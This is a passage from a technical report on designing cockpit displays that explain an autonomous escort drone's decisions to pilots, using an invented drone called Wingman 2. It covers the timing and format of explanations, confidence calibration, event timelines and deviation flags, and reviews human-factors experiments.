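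A simulator can fit a briefing, a flight and a debrief into an hour. An instructor can also pause the simulation, spend ten minutes explaining why the aircraft turned, and then resume, which is impossible in a real flight. Kendall bases his case for simulator training on his experience and offers no experimental results, but the training is a reasonable way for operators to build a mental model of how the aircraft makes decisions.

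Repetition could also lead pilots to trust the drone more than its accuracy justifies. If the simulated Wingman 2 always classifies radars correctly, pilots will learn to accept every detour. The simulator should reproduce the real classifier's mistakes in the conditions where they occur. A pilot could still finish the course without seeing a mistake, so the simulator may have to show them more often than they really happen. The instructor should then tell trainees the real rate.

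### A rule for choosing the moment

A designer can choose when to explain a decision by considering how much harm a mistake would do, whether the operator can undo it, and whether the operator has time to notice the explanation, read and understand it, decide what to do, and send an order. The rule below follows from the arguments above, but it is untested.

| Harm from a mistake | Can the operator undo it? | Is there time to respond first? | When to explain |
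|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | No | Yes | Before the action, which waits for consent |
| Serious | No | No | In the briefing, where a commander allows or forbids the action, with a short notice as it happens |
| Serious | Yes | Either | At once, with the deadline for undoing it and details on demand |
| Minor | Either | Either | On demand in flight, otherwise in the debrief |

Suppose Wingman 2's pilot needs 20 seconds to respond to a request. The drone turned 11 seconds after detecting the signal. At 250 metres per second, waiting another 20 seconds would take it 5 km closer to the missiles. That would be safe if their range began 30 km ahead, but reckless if it began 3 km ahead. A needless detour adds only four minutes and uses some fuel, and the pilot can cancel it, so Wingman 2 may as well turn before asking in both cases. Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension in the Army experiment,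 but asking for consent before every minor detour would soon burden the pilot.

By that reasoning the detour is minor and its explanation could wait for the debrief. But the pilot needs to know the cause of the detour during the flight, because the fighter may be heading toward the same missiles. If their range begins 30 km ahead of the fighter, which is also flying at 250 metres per second, the pilot has two minutes to change course, and failing to do so may be irreversible. The designer therefore has to apply the rule to each piece of information as well as to the action, and consider what the operator might do without that information.

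The suspected site and its position should appear as Wingman 2 turns. The delay and extra fuel use can appear when the pilot selects the drone, and the rejected options can appear in the debrief. The briefing should cover the 70% rule. If Wingman 2 were proposing to fire on the radar, a mistake could kill people and nobody could undo it, so the drone would have to explain first and wait for consent. If there was no time to wait, it could fire only if a commander had already lawfully authorized that kind of attack.

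The pilot might be dodging another missile at 14:07:32. The interface would still have to warn of the new missile site immediately, since a turn to escape one missile could take the fighter into range of that site. But the warning would have to be limited to a mark on the map and two or three spoken words, and everything else about the detour could wait until the fighter was safe.

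## Presenting a single decision: words, map symbols and confidence

When Wingman 2 turns away at 14:07:32, the pilot should learn about the suspected missile site within a few seconds. The interface can present this information in writing, on the map, by voice or through a combination of these.

| Format | Conveys quickly | Fails in a cockpit when |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | The reason and exact figures | The pilot is looking elsewhere, or several messages arrive together |
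| Map graphics | Where the threat is and which routes it affects | Symbols overlap, or the reason has no location, such as a failing fuel pump |
| Speech | That something new has happened, wherever the pilot is looking | The radio is busy, or the pilot misses a word and has nothing to reread |
| Map and speech | An alert and a location together | The pilot is already overloaded, or the two disagree |

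The choice depends on how much depth the operator needs and how much time they have to respond, according to *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019). It also depends on what the operator is deciding. Aircrew at a 1994 workshop wanted decision aids to present information related to their own decision criteria (Taylor and Reising, 1995, *The Human-Electronic Crew*). One criterion for Wingman 2's pilot is whether the missiles can reach the fighter. The pilot can see this almost at a glance on a map, but would have to work it out from the distance and bearing given in a sentence.

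### Text against graphics

*Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays* (Coxell, Shorter and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on threat displays. The basic display showed each hostile aircraft's type, speed and direction. The researchers added an explanation of where the aircraft's missiles could engage and succeed, as text, graphics or both. The scenarios came from discussions with Royal Air Force aircrew. In the first experiment, participants picked the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. In the second, they judged whether the explanation for a single aircraft was correct.

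Participants could not identify the wrong explanations when they were given as text. Coxell and colleagues suggest that the text lacked transparency, probably because a reader can compare a drawn zone with the rest of the picture but has little to compare a sentence with. Participants in a low-trust condition also made fewer correct decisions than those in a high-trust one, and the low-trust group did particularly badly with text alone.

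People who received the explanations also remembered the hostile aircraft less well than people who saw only the basic display. In *Designing information fusion*, Waldron found a similar problem when pilots and students later had to recall locations from displays that combined several sources into one picture. People may remember less when the display combines the information for them. The mark for the missile site should therefore stay on the map after Wingman 2 has passed it, because the pilot may not remember the site's location on the way home.

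*Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* (Bunting, Selcon and colleagues, 1997) tested the graphics on military pilots who fought one another in a simulator. Pilots attacked better and understood the situation better when the display showed both sides' missile zones, but they evaded better when it showed only the enemy's. Wingman 2's pilot needs to stay out of range, so the map should show the site's missile zone and can leave out the fighter's own.

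The shape may not need to be elaborate. Stedmon and Selcon tested simplified zones, including a plain circle, and concluded that they might be useful to pilots. A circle still has to allow for error in the site's position. In a hypothetical case where the site's missiles reach 20 km and its position is accurate to 3 km, the circle should have a radius of 23 km.

Graphics work less well for reasons that aren't tied to a location. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a driving study, used a green line on the track to show some drivers where to go, but gave the reason in speech because it seemed too complex for a simple picture. A missile symbol on the map gives most of the reason for Wingman 2's detour, but a turn to save fuel would need words.

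### What speech adds

In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) tested speech on 400 people, who were not required to have experience with drones. Participants watched videos of a drone getting into trouble, for example in strong wind at high altitude, then had seven seconds to choose among six responses. One group heard only beeps, another also saw the relevant icons light up, and a third saw the icons and heard a sentence about the problem. In 13 of the 20 scenarios, these groups chose correctly 49%, 57% and 68% of the time, respectively. No group heard speech without the icons, so the result supports using the two together, not speech alone.

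The researchers dropped the other seven scenarios after looking at the results. Across all 20, the figures were 49%, 51% and 57%. In five of the dropped scenarios, the display highlighted a damaged camera or propeller, and many participants chose to land even though another icon, which nothing drew their attention to, showed that landing was impossible. Wingman 2's display could cause a similar mistake if it marked the missile site but not the mountains blocking the fighter's way around it.

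Participants responded no faster to fragments than to full sentences, even though "Strong wind! High altitude!" took 2.1 seconds to play and the full sentence took 3.2. They were also slightly less accurate with the fragments, though this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.068). Pilots are used to clipped radio phrases and would probably handle fragments better.

Speech can also hurt an operator's performance. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which sound improved remote operators' decisions when workload was low but harmed their spatial orientation when it was high. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a cockpit guidance system that uses visual cues, with little or no speech, when it estimates that the pilot is overloaded. But an overloaded pilot is also likely to miss a new mark on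 the map, so a missile warning should keep its two or three spoken words.

People can overlook text. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play a cooking game with text explanations, the same explanations as speech, or none. Several players did not notice the text at the bottom of the screen until the later rounds, while everyone noticed the speech. Neither format significantly improved scores. Players who heard speech also felt less of a bond with their software partner (3.2 out of 7, against 4.3 with text and 4.7 with no explanation).

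Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that this happened because the software selected its task again at every step, so it often announced one thing and did another. Speech made the contradiction hard to miss. Only ten players heard speech, so the result is tentative, but it is a good reason for Wingman 2 to announce a detour only once it has committed to it.

### Explanation boxes for several small drones

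These choices become harder when an interface must explain decisions by several aircraft at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, designed an interface for people supervising four small drones on a search mission. Whenever a drone changed its behaviour, a pop-up showed the event, the drone's response, the reason and the changes in speed and altitude. When 26 students reviewed recordings, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. Several wanted shorter pop-ups, and one wanted the information needed to understand a decision shown in one place.

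The redesigned interface put a short pair of phrases, such as "mist" and "flying lower and slower", beside the drone on the map. A larger box with frames from the drone's camera opened only when the software's confidence was below a threshold. Seventy-eight online workers without drone expertise each watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers paused each video after an explanation and asked viewers what was happening.

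When two events happened at once, 64% of the workers understood both with the short version and 48% with the detailed one. Each video averaged only about 16 viewers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the complaints also support the short version. Workers made 22 comments about things happening too fast and eight about too much information at once. One experienced participant wrote, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone," and also saw little need for weather alerts.

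The short version did not protect people from the software's mistakes. In one video, a drone made a mistake with high confidence, so the larger box never opened, and only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the error. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept software's suggestions without question. But every video included explanations, so the study could not compare results with and without them.

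Participants could correctly report about four details on average, and the researchers recommend showing no more than four. That limit is a sensible starting point, although it may be different for a trained pilot than for someone watching an unfamiliar video. The researchers also expect that helping people check a decision would work better than showing a confidence score, but they did not test this. Operators can easily check whether a person is on the ground by looking at camera frames. A camera can't capture a radar signal, so the nearest equivalent for Wingman 2 is to show whether Wingman 1 also detected the signal and from which direction.

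### Showing confidence

The display could show Wingman 2's confidence as a number (82%), a band (80–90%), a range (74–88%) or a verbal label ("likely"). A band is a category the designer fixed in advance, while a range shows the uncertainty in the score itself.

Verbal labels are easy to say aloud, but people interpret them differently. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes a survey in which 23 intelligence officers attached different numbers to the same expressions. Official definitions can also be too broad. On the scale used by the UN's climate panel, "likely" covers 66–100%, so it would describe both the 82% signal that Wingman 2 avoided and a 68% signal that the aircraft would fly past.

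Teaching operators what the labels mean may not be enough. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) told 200 people their chances of winning a small lottery, either in words or in numbers, and asked what price they would sell their tickets for. When the chances were medium or high, people who saw words set lower prices than those who saw numbers, even when they had translated the words into the intended number.

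Numbers are more precise, but people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. "Missile radar 82%" is clearer than "Confidence 82%" because it shows which claim the figure applies to.

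The guidelines in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommend numbers where people expect them, and categories or suggested actions elsewhere. Pilots work with figures all the time, so a number beside the map symbol seems reasonable. A label such as "high confidence" would be nearly useless, since under the 70% rule it would appear with every detour of this kind. A range takes longer to read, so the interface can show it only when the pilot asks.

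### What an 82% score means

If Wingman 2's scores are accurate, about 82 of every 100 signals that receive this score come from missile-site radars. The pilot can't tell from the score whether the site has missiles ready or whether they can reach the fighter.

It also depends on how common missile sites are. Suppose the developers trained and tested the classifier on equal numbers of missile-site radars and other radars. A score of 82% then means that a missile-site radar is 4.56 times as likely as another radar to produce the signal (0.82 ÷ 0.18). If only one in five radars along today's route belongs to a missile site, the odds of a missile site are 1 to 4 before taking the signal into account. Multiplying those odds by 4.56 gives 1.14 to 1, or a chance of about 53%. At 53%, Wingman 2's own rule would have kept it on the route. Developers should therefore adjust the scores for the area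 where the aircraft will fly, and the briefing should state which mix of radars they assumed.

### Checking that the scores are accurate

Developers can check the scores by collecting many signals whose sources they know, grouping them by score and counting how many in each group really came from missile sites. Here are some invented results:

| Score | Signals | Average score | Share from missile sites | Gap |
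|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 71% | 4 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 92% | 3 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives each group weight according to its size:

(200 × 4 + 200 × 12 + 100 × 3) ÷ 500 = 7 points

The average does not show the worst group, which includes Wingman 2's 82%. The number of signals also matters. With 200 signals, chance would usually move the 72% by no more than about 6 points either way, so a 12-point gap is probably real. With 20 signals, chance could move it by about 20 points, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

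Developers have to repeat the check for each kind of terrain, because scores that are too low over open country and too high near airports can look accurate when combined. They also need signals from places the drones avoided, because if crews learn the truth only about radars the drones flew past, the sample will leave out most of the high scores.

Accurate scores can still be uninformative. If 60% of all signals came from missile sites, a classifier that answered "60%" every time would pass this test perfectly without helping the pilot. Developers must also check that missile sites usually receive higher scores than other radars. If a language model writes the cockpit message, it should copy the classifier's figure and never supply its own. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that the confidence a language model states depends more on how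 committed it is to an answer than on whether the answer is correct.

### A first line and a second layer

In a layered display, the first line gives the action and the reason, such as "Avoiding suspected missile site". Selecting it opens a second layer with the evidence, including the time and direction of the signal, the 11% chance that it came from an air-traffic radar, and whether Wingman 1 also detected it. This layer can also show the delay, the extra fuel needed and the deadline for a recall.

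Waldron, Duggan and colleagues, in *Information Fusion for Situation Awareness in the Cockpit*, compared three displays in a simulated jet: one that combined the information, one that combined it but let the pilot open the details, and one that kept it separate. Their results suggested that combining information can by itself harm performance. They tested only six pilots, but the finding is a reason to keep the evidence easy to access.

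Still, the pilot may never open the second layer. In the small-drone study, over 80% of the workers checked the camera video, or mentioned wanting to, when one event occurred, but only about 20% checked both videos when two events occurred. The first layer should therefore include anything that could change the pilot's next move, such as a second radar close to the fighter. The second layer should open with one press and not cover the fighter's own route.

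### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" by giving only the facts that separate the two.

| Pilot's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why turn and not stay on the route? | The route enters missile range, which the rules forbid at 70% confidence or more |
| Why fly around and not circle short? | Circling would take eight minutes, and the limit is five |
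| Why did Wingman 2 turn and not Wingman 1? | Only Wingman 2's route entered missile range |

Each answer is short because it leaves out whatever the alternatives have in common. None of them includes fuel, for example, because fuel did not rule out any option.

The software has to infer which alternative the pilot has in mind. The briefed plan is the best default, because the pilot expected it. The pilot could ask about another option by touching it on the map. If the software infers the wrong alternative, its answer can be true but useless. For example, a pilot who wonders why Wingman 2 didn't ask permission learns nothing from being told how long circling would have taken. A default would also help programs like the one by Love and colleagues to choose among several explanations. None of the cockpit experiments above tested contrastive answers, so the value of such answers to a busy pilot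 is still an assumption.

### Three messages for Wingman 2

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Too little | "Wingman 2 rerouting." |
| Too much | "Wingman 2 left the briefed route at 14:07:32. Radar receiver detected ground emitter at 14:07:21, position accurate to 3 km. Classification: missile-site radar 82%, air-traffic radar 11%, other 7%. Options compared: stay on route, circle short, fly around. Circling rejected, eight minutes late. Selected fly around. Delay four minutes, fuel 6%. New waypoints sent to autopilot." |
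| Adequate | Spoken: "Wingman 2 avoiding suspected missile site." On the map: the site's estimated position, a circle for its missile range, the label "Missile radar 82%" and Wingman 2's new route. Everything else opens when the pilot selects the aircraft. |

The first version repeats what the map already shows. Its wording would be the same if Wingman 2 had turned because of a storm, so the pilot has to ask or guess why it turned.

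The second message is accurate and complete enough for a debrief. Its 56 words would take about 15 seconds to say at the speaking rate of the full sentence in the experiment by Gundappa and colleagues. At 250 metres per second, the fighter would cover nearly 4 km in that time. The message also omits the site's location, giving only how accurately the receiver measured it.

The third takes less than two seconds to hear. The spoken words give the cause and prompt the pilot to look at the map, where the circle shows whether the fighter is heading into range. The pilot can then act without reading a sentence. The word "suspected" and the 82% show that the software could be wrong, and the mark gives the pilot something to check. For example, a pilot who knows there is an airport at that spot has good reason to suspect an air-traffic radar and can open the second layer before deciding whether to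 call Wingman 2 back.

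## Building timelines and event logs

A pilot who looks away from Wingman 2 for 90 seconds may miss the spoken warning, the turn and the new mark on the map. An event log, a time-stamped list of what the aircraft sensed, concluded and did, would include all three. A timeline places the same events along a time axis and adds planned events. These displays can help an operator catch up after an interruption, see which decision led to which, and foresee when several aircraft will need attention at once.

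A raw log does none of this well. If both escorts record their position once a second, the four lines about the detour are mixed in with 180 lines of positions after 90 seconds. The log includes the radar signal and the turn but doesn't link them. It also ends at the present, so it gives the pilot no warning that the fighter will soon be within range of the missiles.

### Change lists and replays

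*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) reports that interruptions raise people's error rates and disrupt team coordination. One cause is change blindness, the tendency to miss even large changes while looking away or concentrating on something else. In an experiment described in Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, people monitored up to 40 aircraft for threatening changes, sometimes after a minute of mental arithmetic. With only a map of the current situation, they correctly identified 34% of the critical changes.

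CHEX (Change History Explicit) detects changes automatically and lists them in a table beside the map. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and users can sort the rows by time, aircraft or type of change. On a crowded screen, people identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the map alone. A table without the link to the map also helped, but users had to search the map for each aircraft. Red circles around the changed aircraft brought no further improvement, probably because they all looked alike and cluttered the map.

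In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes tested whether a replay works at least as well as a list. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft in 15-minute scenarios. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 or 120 seconds, while the aircraft kept moving. The replay ran at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took six seconds to watch.

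| Display | Significant changes reported | Average time to report a change after an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 23 seconds |
| Map and replay | 60% | 32 seconds |
| Map and replay with changes marked | Nearly 80% | Not reported |
| Map and CHEX | 100% | 10 seconds |

People missed changes in the replay much as they did live, and the real situation kept changing while they watched. They still used the plain replay more than 30 times per scenario, so the fact that operators like a tool is poor evidence that it works. A fifth display marked changed aircraft on the live map without describing the changes. People using it missed few changes but made more errors than with any other display, because they often had to guess what had changed.

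The results favour a list that names each change and links it to the map. They don't rule out replay for a debrief, when the crew has no other task and wants to know how events unfolded. CHEX also benefited from test conditions that a cockpit would not offer. Finding changes was the participants' only task, and the software detected every significant one.

### When the list adds to the load

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) tested CHEX on busier people. Fifty-one students defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, judging how soon each would arrive and launching missiles, while also watching for aircraft that turned hostile. About half had CHEX. Those with CHEX missed about as many critical changes as the others (14.9% against 13.2%), rated the mental load higher (7.2 out of 10 against 6.3) and let significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship (p = 0.008). They spent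 only 2.4% of their time looking at the CHEX table. For 39 other students who only had to detect changes, CHEX reduced both the number they missed and the mental load.

This version of CHEX listed every change, 33 in each four-minute scenario, or about one every seven seconds. Only eight were critical, and nothing distinguished them from the rest. The lack of filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because the same table helped the students who had only one task. But a pilot in combat is more like the busier students, and probably needs a much shorter list.

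The experiment did not interrupt the students, so it doesn't show that a list fails someone who has been away. Evidence from drone supervision suggests that a record of past events can help. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings studied an interactive timeline of past events on a side display, designed for a mission commander supervising a team of drone operators in a simulation. People recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with the aid, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*. Pilot studies described in Sasangohar's earlier thesis had found a trend towards better recovery times and decision accuracy.

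A timeline may also be unnecessary if the aircraft are easy to follow. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes an Air Force display that showed each drone's current task in a diagram and let the operator go back along a timeline to inspect past events. In two experiments, the display had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance, and participants made little use of the timeline. Hughes and colleagues suspect the missions were too predictable. In the second experiment, for example, the drones always had to find a stranded soldier before they could escort the rescue convoy.

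The best place for new information may depend on what the operator is doing. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) recommend quiet notices in a side list during normal monitoring, with details appearing on the map only when the user selects them. But when people supervised a mission, showing new messages on the map immediately worked better than waiting for a request, as long as older messages stayed hidden. St. John and Smallman suggest that the extra clutter may be worthwhile just after an interruption, when the operator's main task is catching up.

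### Foreseeing a clash of tasks

The part of a timeline that shows the future can also distract people from the present. *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes an earlier experiment with four displays for a person directing four armed drones. One listed the schedule in a table, and another drew it as coloured bars. The third, an "active" timeline, also shaded periods when two or more drones would need attention at once, and recommended asking headquarters to postpone a target. The fourth left arming and firing to the software unless the operator cancelled.

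The displays made little difference when the plan seldom changed. When it changed often, people using the active timeline performed worst. They repeatedly requested postponements to perfect the future schedule and neglected the weapons they had to arm and fire now. The researchers concluded that people needed help deciding when to stop, so they added a bar showing how likely headquarters was to grant a request.

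They also designed StarVis, a small shape for each drone that grew spikes when its schedule had problems. Spikes on the left meant that the drone would reach a target late, and spikes on the right meant a clash with another drone's tasks. Ticking a box beside a target added yellow spikes to show what would happen if headquarters postponed it. The "local" version showed the effect on only that drone, while the "global" version showed the effect on all four and let people combine several postponements.

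Fifteen people, none with military experience, each flew two 30-minute missions with one of three displays. Those with the local version scored higher than those with a plain timeline (p = 0.028) or the global version (p = 0.003). The global version gave no measurable benefit over the plain timeline (p = 0.48). Its users often ticked and unticked the same box, apparently because one tick could alter all four shapes and they couldn't tell what had changed. Brzezinski and Cummings conclude that these people would have been better off without the aid, but their comparison doesn't show that it lowered scores.

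With five people per display, a few skilled players could account for much of the difference. The best performer, who had the local version, hardly used it and said, "I did the same things it did in my head." People with the local version also had higher situation-awareness scores, but the researchers calculated those scores partly from missed targets and completed changes of plan, so the scores overlap with performance.

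The most successful participants concentrated on late arrivals, which meant a missed target unless somebody acted. They mostly left the clashes alone, since these meant only that the operator might be busy. A timeline should therefore clearly mark losses that will happen unless somebody acts, and show possible busy periods faintly. If Wingman 2's pilot is considering a recall, the display could show that drone's new rejoining time and fuel, and mention other aircraft only if the recall would cause them a serious problem.

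### Choosing events automatically

Building a timeline starts with deciding which events to keep. The simplest method is to use rules, which St. John and Smallman call "trip wires", that designers write after asking operators what they care about. For an escort, the rules might select any departure from the briefed route, loss of the radio link, or drop in fuel below the planned reserve.

When software scores its options, the scores can also help determine which choices belong on the timeline. In the version of Wingman 2 that adds up penalties, flying around the site scored 10 and staying on the route scored 24.6. The large gap means the choice mattered, at least under the planner's scoring. If two routes had scored 10 and 10.1, the timeline could leave the choice out.

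However, this method repeats the software's mistakes. If the classifier misclassified a missile site as an air-traffic radar, the planner would rate the route as safe, and the most important decision of the flight would look trivial. The selection should therefore also use evidence from outside the planner, such as another aircraft classifying the same signal differently or the pilot overriding a choice.

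### MARS and large exercises

In a large exercise such as the US Air Force's Red Flag, dozens of aircraft may fly in one mission. Afterwards, the pilots use recordings to reconstruct what happened, and the mission commander picks the points to discuss. The Mission Analysis and Review System (MARS), from Lockheed Martin and MIT, automates some of that work. *Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions* (Craven, Oden and colleagues, 2019) explains how MARS divides a mission into phases and scores whether the force met its objectives.

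Written rules first label what each aircraft is doing, such as orbiting or avoiding a threat. A neural network then uses these labels to divide the mission into four phases: the escorts enter enemy airspace, the strike aircraft follow, the strike takes place, and everyone leaves. The timeline shows each phase as a bar and each failure, such as a missed objective, as a tick. Double-clicking a bar or tick moves the replay to that moment, so the crew no longer has to search the whole recording.

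The team tested MARS on 24 simulated missions with 18 friendly aircraft. Most included a deliberate problem, such as bombing the wrong target. An F-22 pilot who had commanded Red Flag missions marked the phases and judged the objectives. On missions not used in training, the network's phase labels agreed with the pilot's 90–92% of the time on average, but only 69–75% on the worst mission.

Scoring the objectives was harder. A separate program learned logical rules about what must always be true, what must happen eventually and what must happen first. One rule required the force to shoot down at least half of the enemy aircraft before the strike aircraft released their weapons. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 92–96%, but for objectives that figure comes from the training missions. On held-out missions, accuracy was 67%, 71% and 88% for the three objectives tested. The 67% was for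 air superiority, where always answering "achieved" would have scored the same.

A commander should therefore treat the scores as suggestions. The rules are readable, though, and Craven and colleagues could see that one unnecessarily required the force to destroy every enemy aircraft before the strike ended. A reviewer could delete that requirement. The labels come largely from the aircraft's movements, so they can't show an aircraft's real reasons, and neither can the sentences from the Southeast University system.

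### Wingman 2 after 90 seconds

Suppose, still in the invented example, that an engine warning takes the pilot's attention at 14:06:50 and the pilot looks back at 14:08:20. The fighter was two minutes from missile range when Wingman 2 turned, so it will get there at 14:09:32. The pilot has 72 seconds left and should see something like this:

| Status | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| New | 14:07:32 | Wingman 2 left route to avoid suspected missile site (82%) |
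| Now | 14:08:20 | Wingman 2 on detour; Wingman 1 on route |
| Next | 14:09:32 | Your aircraft enters missile range on present course |
| Later | 14:21:40 | Wingman 2 expected back, four minutes late |

The "Next" line should stand out most because it is the only one with a deadline for the pilot. Wingman 2's decision record doesn't include it, so the display has to calculate it from the site's position and the fighter's course, and update it whenever either changes.

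The first line groups four records into one episode, which begins with the radar signal and ends when Wingman 2 rejoins. The pilot can open the line to see the separate records. If the drone's confidence later drops to 40%, the display should update this line and mark it as new again, so that the pilot doesn't have to work out what happened from several lines.

The entry also links the action to the reason for it, which the software takes from the decision record. If the record contains no reason, the entry should read "reason unknown", since a guess would look just as certain as a recorded fact.

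Marking what the pilot hasn't seen is harder, because the display has to detect when the pilot was away. An eye tracker could show where the pilot looked, but not whether the pilot noticed what was there. In the 2016 experiment, students sometimes looked at an aircraft that had turned hostile and still missed the change, and those using CHEX did so more often. It seems safer to keep the "new" label until the pilot selects the entry or presses a button to clear the whole list.

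Finally, each entry needs a link to the map. Selecting the first line should highlight the suspected site, the place where Wingman 2 turned and its new route. The site and its missile range should already be on the map when the pilot looks back, since 72 seconds leave little time for opening entries.

### False causes, hindsight and clocks

When one event closely follows another on a timeline, readers tend to assume that the first caused the second. If Wingman 1 sent a routine fuel report at 14:07:29, three seconds before Wingman 2 turned, a pilot might wrongly conclude that Wingman 2 turned because its partner was short of fuel. The display should connect two events only if the decision record shows that the software used the first in choosing the second. Even then the link may be incomplete, so developers need to test it by rerunning the decision with that input changed.

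Hindsight bias is a greater danger in the debrief. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If intelligence staff later find that the radar belonged to an airport, the 82% figure will look like an obvious mistake, and the crew may blame the software for a choice that was reasonable given the evidence it had.

The log should therefore keep the original classification and add any correction as a separate, later entry. The debrief display could also hide the outcome at first. The crew would see the data Wingman 2 had at 14:07:30, decide what they would have done, and only then learn what the radar was. This takes longer, so a squadron might reserve it for the decisions it most wants to learn from.

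If aircraft clocks disagree, a combined timeline can show events in the wrong order. Suppose Wingman 2 detects a radar at 14:07:21 and Wingman 1 detects it three seconds later, but Wingman 1's clock is four seconds slow. The timeline would show Wingman 1 detecting the radar first, at 14:07:20, and the crew might think Wingman 1 had alerted Wingman 2.

An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 0.07 seconds an hour. A difference of several seconds between two logs more likely means that somebody set a clock wrongly, or that a computer recorded when a message arrived instead of when the event happened. Logs should store both times. Satellite signals can keep the clocks synchronized, but an enemy may jam them, so the aircraft also need a way to compare clocks by radio.

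To do this, Wingman 1 sends a message at *t*₁ by its own clock. Wingman 2 receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, both by its own clock, and Wingman 1 receives the reply at *t*₄. If the message and the reply take equally long to travel, Wingman 2's clock is ahead by:

offset = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] ÷ 2

For example, if the four readings are 0.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 0.3 seconds, the offset is (4.1 + 3.9) ÷ 2 = 4 seconds. The software can then add four seconds to Wingman 1's times before combining the logs. If the message and the reply take different times to travel, the estimate is wrong by half the difference. When two events are closer together than that error, the timeline should show them as simultaneous, unless one is a message that the other aircraft had to receive before it could act.

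## Flagging departures from the plan or from expected behaviour

A deviation flag signals that an aircraft has departed from its plan or expected behaviour, prompting a pilot who is busy with something else to check the timeline or log. The flag also has to give a reason. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. As the fleet grew, their average score for noticing how the mission was going rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but their score for understanding it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. A flag that only attracted attention would have helped them with noticing, which they already did well.

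### Four meanings of a flag

| What the flag means | What the software compares | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the briefed route | Position and new waypoints with the plan | Wingman 2 turns away at 14:07:32 |
| Breach of a rule | The action with the limits set for the mission | It begins a six-minute detour when the limit is five |
| Behaviour unusual for this system | The action with the system's past flights | It circles twice and records no reason |
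| Conditions outside those it was tested in | Surroundings and sensor inputs with the test records | The signal comes from a type of radar that the classifier has never met |

The turn at 14:07:32 departed only from the planned route, and Wingman 2's 70% rule required it. If the drone had flown straight on, it would have followed the plan but broken the rule, and a flag based only on the route would not have appeared. A label such as "Wingman 2 deviation" would also make a correct turn look like a fault. The flag therefore has to name the kind of departure and the reason for it.

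Passing a rule check doesn't prove that the decision was right, because the check accepts the classifier's 82% without question.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that separates broken rules from unusual behaviour. It checks a simulated drone's readings against 44 rules, some of which apply only in one phase of the flight, such as take-off. Five statistical models also classify each reading as normal or abnormal. The detector raises an alert if the drone breaks a rule or if most of the models classify the reading as abnormal, and the alert shows which of these happened. People rated their understanding of the problem at 6.6 out of 7 with these alerts and 3.2 with the raw data. The alerts explain broken rules much better than unusual behaviour, because when only the models flag a reading, the user learns that something is unusual but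 not what it is.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows that software for finding the runway in camera images during a landing needs more than one check for untested conditions. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits the designers specified. Another checks whether image properties such as brightness resemble those of the training images. A third checks the neural network's internal activity for signs that it is making a mistake, which is closer than the other two to a check for unusual behaviour.

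Training data can differ considerably from the specified limits. Only about 64% of the training images Dario and colleagues used fell within the limits they had set for the software. They also point out that a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. A flag for untested conditions is therefore a reason for caution, not evidence of an error. If Wingman 2 meets an unfamiliar radar, the flag should warn that the 82% figure may be unreliable, because developers could have checked such figures only on radars they knew about.

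### Behaviour envelopes

Expected behaviour depends on the situation. *Behavior Envelopes for Defining Performance Metrics in Complex Scenarios* (Phillips, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to specify it. A behaviour envelope consists of a context, the expectations for that context, and a score for how well the observed behaviour fits them. The score is graded because skilled behaviour is seldom simply correct or incorrect.

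An invented envelope for Wingman 2 might look like this:

- **Context:** Wingman 2 is escorting the fighter and is at least 70% confident that there is a missile site ahead.
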